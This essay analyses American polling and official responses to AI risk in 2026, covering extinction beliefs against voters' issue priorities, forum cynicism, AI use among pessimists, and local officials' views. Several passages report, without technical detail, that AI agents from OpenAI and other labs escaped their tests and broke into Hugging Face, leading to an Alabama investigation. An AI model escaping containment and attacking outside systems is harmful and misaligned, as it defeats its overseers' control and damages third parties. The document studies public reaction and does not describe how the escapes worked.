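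Some evidence suggests that opinions are not yet fixed. In the Annenberg panel, the correlation between people's two answers about AI's impact on the country was 0.64, where 1 would mean that everyone kept the same position relative to everyone else. Many people's answers must have moved up or down, although the average hardly changed. Some people may have answered carelessly one of the times, so the figure may overstate how many changed their minds.

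### Why technical forums sound more cynical

Accusations of marketing were common in online discussion of GPT-2, Mythos and the Hugging Face breach, far more common than one would expect from a figure of 26%. This may be partly because cynical readers are more willing to comment. But the readers of a technical forum, including those who never comment, also differ from the public.

To suspect a stunt, a person needs some idea of who would gain from it. Regular readers of Hacker News know that OpenAI and Anthropic are rivals, that both want to sell shares, and that OpenAI once withheld a model that turned out to be fairly harmless. Someone with no opinion of Altman is unlikely to have a theory about his motives. A thread about a company's announcement is also a natural place to discuss the company itself.

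People who work with AI also tend to like it more. According to Wiblin's summary of Pew's surveys, 76% of AI experts expected to benefit personally from the technology, compared with 24% of the public. A programmer who finds AI useful every day may look for a hidden motive behind a warning that a worried teacher would accept. Yam said much of the debate about AI takes place in "elite circles" and reminded Wiblin that about half of Americans have no college degree.

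YouGov interviews from April 2026 give some idea of how other people express distrust. An AI interviewer asked 1,184 American adults what they would say to the leaders of the biggest AI companies. The interviews began eight days after Anthropic announced it would withhold Mythos. Among the participants, 32% brought up corporate responsibility and trust, and 20% brought up long-term existential risk. One woman wanted strict government regulation because "I do not trust them to make decisions not influenced by profits". In the quotations YouGov published, nobody accuses the companies of inventing the danger.

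YouGov chose the quotations, and the participants had volunteered to talk to a machine, so the quotations are not representative either. But the participants mostly feared that the companies would care too little about the risks, while the usual complaint on technical forums is that the companies talk about them too much.

The forums can still be right, as were the specialists who said that GPT-2 contained few new ideas. A small group of knowledgeable people can be the first to notice that a company is exaggerating. Their comments are evidence about the company's claim, which readers can check against the technical details, but poor evidence of what the public thinks.

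## Did concern become a priority or lead to action?

By the summer of 2026, more than a quarter of American voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only about one in twenty named AI among their top two issues. In the November midterm elections, the most visible AI issue was the dispute over data centres. Officials can act even when voters don't prioritise AI, and Alabama reportedly opened an investigation after AI agents escaped from their tests. But 2026 had so many alarming episodes that almost any official action was likely to follow one, even if the episode didn't cause it.

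### Believing in extinction and ranking it low

Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters for the online magazine The Argument. The poll ran from 29 May to 3 June 2026, after Anthropic had withheld Claude Mythos but before the Hugging Face breach. In it, 27% said AI was likely to make humanity extinct, and 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of all respondents said extinction was likely but did not put AI in their top two.

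Subtracting 25% from 27% leaves 2% of voters who did both. Among those who thought extinction likely, the share who ranked AI in their top two was therefore

$$\frac{27\%-25\%}{27\%}=\frac{2}{27}\approx 7.4\%$$

Among all voters, 6% treated AI as a top issue, compared with about 5.5% (4 out of 73) of those who did not call extinction likely. On these figures, people who expected AI to end the human race were hardly more likely than others to treat it as a top issue.

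Rounding makes that comparison uncertain. The 27% could be anything from 26.5% to 27.5%, and the 25% anything from 24.5% to 25.5%, so between 1% and 3% of voters did both. That means between 4% and 11% of believers ranked AI highly. Because the 6% is also rounded, believers could be anywhere from half as likely to three times as likely as other voters to rank AI highly. Jain writes "exactly one-quarter", and if he means 25.0%, the share of believers who ranked AI highly narrows to between 6% and 9%. In every case, at least about nine in ten believers put two other issues first.

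The headline's "don't care" goes too far. Someone who picks the cost of living and healthcare may still care about other issues. She may also think extinction is likely but a long way off, or that Congress can do nothing about it.

Jain and his colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs think the danger stays theoretical for voters who don't see AI's effects in their own lives. Jain compares it to abortion. Ending *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that had protected abortion rights, was always unpopular, but polls did not show how badly it would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court overturned it. If he is right, an issue can become a priority very quickly without anyone changing their beliefs. But the Hugging Face breach happened at a company most people have never heard of and did not directly affect their lives the way losing a legal right does, so his theory gives little reason to expect that it would have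 had the same effect.

Another possible explanation is that many of the 27% had not thought much about extinction before a pollster asked. A deeply held belief should affect which issues people rank highly, and this one seems to have had little effect. The Argument could test this by asking the same voters again a month later. If many of those who said "likely" changed their answer, the gap between belief and priority would be smaller than it appears, because those voters had not firmly held the belief in the first place.

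### A second measure, and what AI has to compete with

Puck's *July 2026 Omnibus Topline* (2026) gives similar results for 1,004 likely voters, who answered between 9 and 13 July. OpenAI's models were escaping and breaking into Hugging Face during those days, but nobody had announced it yet. Respondents chose the biggest and second-biggest issues facing the country from a list of sixteen. AI was the first choice of 2% and the first or second choice of 4%, compared with 45% for the cost of living and 30% for political corruption. In its *June 2026 Omnibus Topline* (2026), the polling firm Echelon Insights also reported 4% for AI on the same question, asked a month earlier.

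In Puck's poll, 39% of voters thought AI would be more harmful than helpful for humanity, and 4% ranked AI among their top two issues. Even if all of that 4% expected AI to be harmful, about nine in ten of the voters who expected harm put two other issues higher. This matches The Argument's result, although Puck's question about AI was much milder.

The environment and climate change also ranked low in the same poll, at 6%, though campaigners have warned about them for decades. Alec Tyson, a pollster at Ipsos, told The Verge in 2026 that the top issues have only "a certain amount of oxygen" and that the country was living through "a very active moment". Voters worried about prices and a war may not prioritize another issue, even if they think it is serious.

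Voters may also see no way to vote on AI. In the October ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos (2026) poll, 49% of adults trusted neither party to handle AI, the highest share for any of 13 issues. But this can't be the whole explanation, because corruption came second, at 41%, and was still among the top issues in Puck's poll.

An issue that ranks low has plenty of room to rise, and it can also be gaining importance quickly. Blue Rose Research (2026), another polling firm, ranked AI 29th of 39 issues early in 2026 but reported that it had gained more importance over the past year than any other issue.

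### After September, and at the polls

Repeating Puck's question in October would have been very informative because, with samples of about a thousand, a rise from 4% to 7% would have exceeded the margin of error, even after allowing for weighting. The October polls instead measured priorities in other ways, and their figures look much higher.

EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports that 35% of adults in an AP-NORC poll of 8 to 12 October named AI among the most important issues in their vote. In the same poll, 85% named the economy, 84% the cost of living, 69% healthcare and 64% the war with Iran. The 35% for AI is not directly comparable with the 4% in Puck's July poll, because Puck's respondents could choose only two issues, whereas AP-NORC's named more than three of these five on average.

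In the same poll, about four in ten registered voters wanted new laws on AI to be a high priority for the next Congress, according to *Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran* (Sanders and Catalini, 2026). About eight in ten wanted lowering the cost of living to be a high priority, and seven in ten wanted the same for ending the war. About as many voters prioritized investigating the Trump administration as prioritized AI laws, and fewer prioritized ending military aid to Israel. So AI was a middling concern when voters could choose several priorities, but a very minor one when they could choose only two.

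The highest figure came from AP-NORC's earlier question about keeping AI under human control, in Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), but respondents did not have to choose between AI and anything else.

| What people said about AI | Date of poll | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Government should prioritise keeping it under human control | Published 8 October 2026 | About 80% |
| New laws on it should be a high priority for Congress | 8–12 October 2026 | About 40% |
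| It is among the most important issues in their vote | 8–12 October 2026 | 35% |
| It is one of their two top issues | 29 May–3 June 2026 | 6% |
| It is one of the country's two biggest issues | 9–13 July 2026 | 4% |
| It is the country's biggest issue | 9–13 July 2026 | 2% |

The rows come from different samples (the second and fourth cover registered voters, and the last two cover likely voters), but the figure probably fell from 80% to 2% mostly because AI was competing with more issues. A campaigner and an opponent could therefore each quote an accurate figure that supports their case.

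The available election-day results fit the low end of the table. *The economy and the state of democracy are voters' top issues* (PBS News, 2026) reports that about four in ten voters named the economy as the most important issue facing the country and about three in ten named the state of democracy. That leaves about 30% for all other issues combined, including healthcare, immigration, the Iran war and AI. A Gallup poll a few weeks earlier, reported in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026), found that voters' top priorities were the economy, healthcare and the war.

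Data centres ranked higher as a voting issue. In the same Gallup poll, 30% of registered voters rated their construction extremely important to their vote, compared with 47% for the situation in Iran, EconoTimes reports. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that large majorities of voters opposed having one built in their community. In Ohio, where data centres were an issue in the Senate race, opponents of local construction voted for the winner, the Democrat Sherrod Brown, according to CBS News (2026). This is weak evidence that the issue helped him. If most Ohio voters also opposed data centres, almost any winner would have done well among opponents, and Democrats may already have been more likely to oppose them.

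In March, the essay *As the US Midterms Approach* (2026) had predicted that AI's political salience would grow, and urged campaigners to organise around more than "the locally salient topic of datacenters". Data centres nevertheless remained the AI issue voters most visibly cared about. Tamilla Triantoro, a business professor at Quinnipiac University, told EconoTimes that AI faces a test of public acceptance "when it acquires a physical address". This supports Jain's view that voters respond to what they can see near home. A rise in AI's salience after September could therefore have had little to do with escaped agents or warnings of extinction.

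### Do worried people use AI less?

Fear could also change people's own use of AI. In Puck's poll, 39% of voters thought AI harmful to humanity, 48% used it often or sometimes, and 25% never used it. Puck does not break down use by opinion, but even if everyone who never used AI thought it harmful, at least 14% of voters (39% minus 25%) thought it harmful and used it anyway. They make up more than a third of those who thought it harmful. The same calculation with Echelon Insights' June figures, 43% and 23%, gives nearly half.

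The Annenberg Public Policy Center's survey of June and July 2026 allows a direct estimate. In that survey, 21% of adults had not used AI in the past month, and 54% of these non-users expected AI's impact on the country to be negative, compared with 39.5% of all adults. The share of pessimists who had not used AI is then

$$\frac{0.21\times 0.54}{0.395}\approx 29\%$$

The same calculation gives 16% for everyone else. So pessimists used AI less, but about seven in ten had still used it within the past month.

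In Annenberg's February and March survey, the gap was much smaller, with about 18% of pessimists and 15% of other adults not using AI. Most of the growth in non-use therefore seems to have been among pessimists. Worried people may have been starting to act on their worries, but the sample of non-users was small enough for chance to explain much of the difference. The cause could also run the other way, since people may become less worried about AI when they find it useful. Some people have to use it at work whatever they think of it. Many of these pessimists may have been thinking of jobs, not extinction.

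### What local officials thought in 2022 and 2023

Officials' opinions may matter more than the public's, because officials can make rules about what worries them. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) put the same questions to two separate random samples of elected officials from American counties, towns and cities in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*. They received 524 complete responses in spring 2022 and 504 in May and June 2023.

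| Share of local officials who | 2022 | 2023 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think government should regulate AI | 56% | 74% | +18 |
| – Republicans | 43% | 68% | +25 |
| – Democrats | 75% | 84% | +9 |
| Expect AI's overall impact up to 2100 to be negative | 35% | 55% | +20 |
| Expect it to be positive | 37% | 22% | −15 |

The margin of error for a change in the whole sample is about six points, so these shifts were not due to chance. They also did not come from a more left-wing sample, because the share of Republicans rose from 55% to 59%. The regulation question gives the cleaner comparison, because the researchers also used the long-term impact question in a survey experiment.

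The officials' views changed at least as much as those of the public, whose concern rose by 14 points on Pew's measure over roughly the same period. The possible causes are the same. Hatz and colleagues emphasise ChatGPT but write that they "cannot rule out other simultaneous influences". Across both surveys, the officials most often expected more surveillance (83%), more misinformation (69%) and weaker data security (64%), and a chatbot threatening its users is not an obvious reason to expect any of these.

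The officials also resembled the public in not treating AI as urgent. Most wanted government to regulate it, but 57% thought their own local government was unlikely to make decisions about AI in the next few years, and more than half did not feel well enough informed to make them.

State legislators were more active. Hatz and colleagues count 191 AI-related bills introduced in the states in 2023, more than five times as many as in 2022. Only 14 became law, and the examples Hatz and colleagues give concern police use of AI, profiling and faked political advertisements. The year's alarming episodes may have made legislators more willing to pass such laws, but the laws dealt with problems other than those the episodes raised.

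### Which official actions followed from an episode?

An alarming episode was clearly one cause of an official action if officials named it as their reason when they acted, though they may have already wanted to act and used the episode as an opportunity. If they did not name it, the fact that they acted after the episode is only weak evidence that it influenced them, because alarming episodes were so frequent in 2026.

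Timing alone is weak evidence that an alarming episode prompted an official action. Even these three episodes cover most of the period from 7 April to 5 December: the Mythos announcement on 7 April, OpenAI's admission on 21 July and Coxon's resignation on 8 September. Of the 242 days in that period, 169 fell within 60 days after at least one of them. An official action on a randomly chosen day would therefore have had about a 70% chance of falling in one of those 60-day windows, even if no official had heard of any of the episodes.

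Alabama's investigation has the most direct reported link to an AI episode. *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation*, an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, attributes the investigation to escapes by models from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. However, an AI system wrote the entry's summary, and its title could wrongly suggest a federal investigation. A statement from Alabama naming the escapes would be much better evidence.

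The entry also treats the state's investigation as confirming "the seriousness and realized harm of the event". This is backwards, because officials investigate to find out how serious an event was. If monitors count official reactions as evidence of harm, an episode that frightens officials will look more harmful than an equally bad one they ignore.

The federal actions are harder to connect to a single episode. On 12 June, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. This was nine weeks after the company withheld Claude Mythos Preview, but only three days after it released two newer models. The April announcement could have prompted the suspension, but the June release is at least as plausible a trigger.

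The White House accord of September 2026 came two months after the breach and in the same month as Coxon's warning. Both could have contributed, but by then company leaders were also asking for more oversight, and the midterm elections were weeks away. President Trump had dismissed such warnings, so any influence the episodes had on the accord may have come through the companies or voters.

The same caution applies to legislative hearings, because a committee may have planned a general hearing on AI before the breach even if it held the hearing afterward. A committee is clearly responding to the breach if it summons OpenAI's staff to explain how their models escaped.

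Even a documented response would not settle whether the breach was a warning shot, because Alabama's investigators could treat the escapes as an ordinary computer crime with an unusual culprit. A law requiring stronger containment for future, more capable models would be better evidence that officials saw the escapes as a sign of worse to come.
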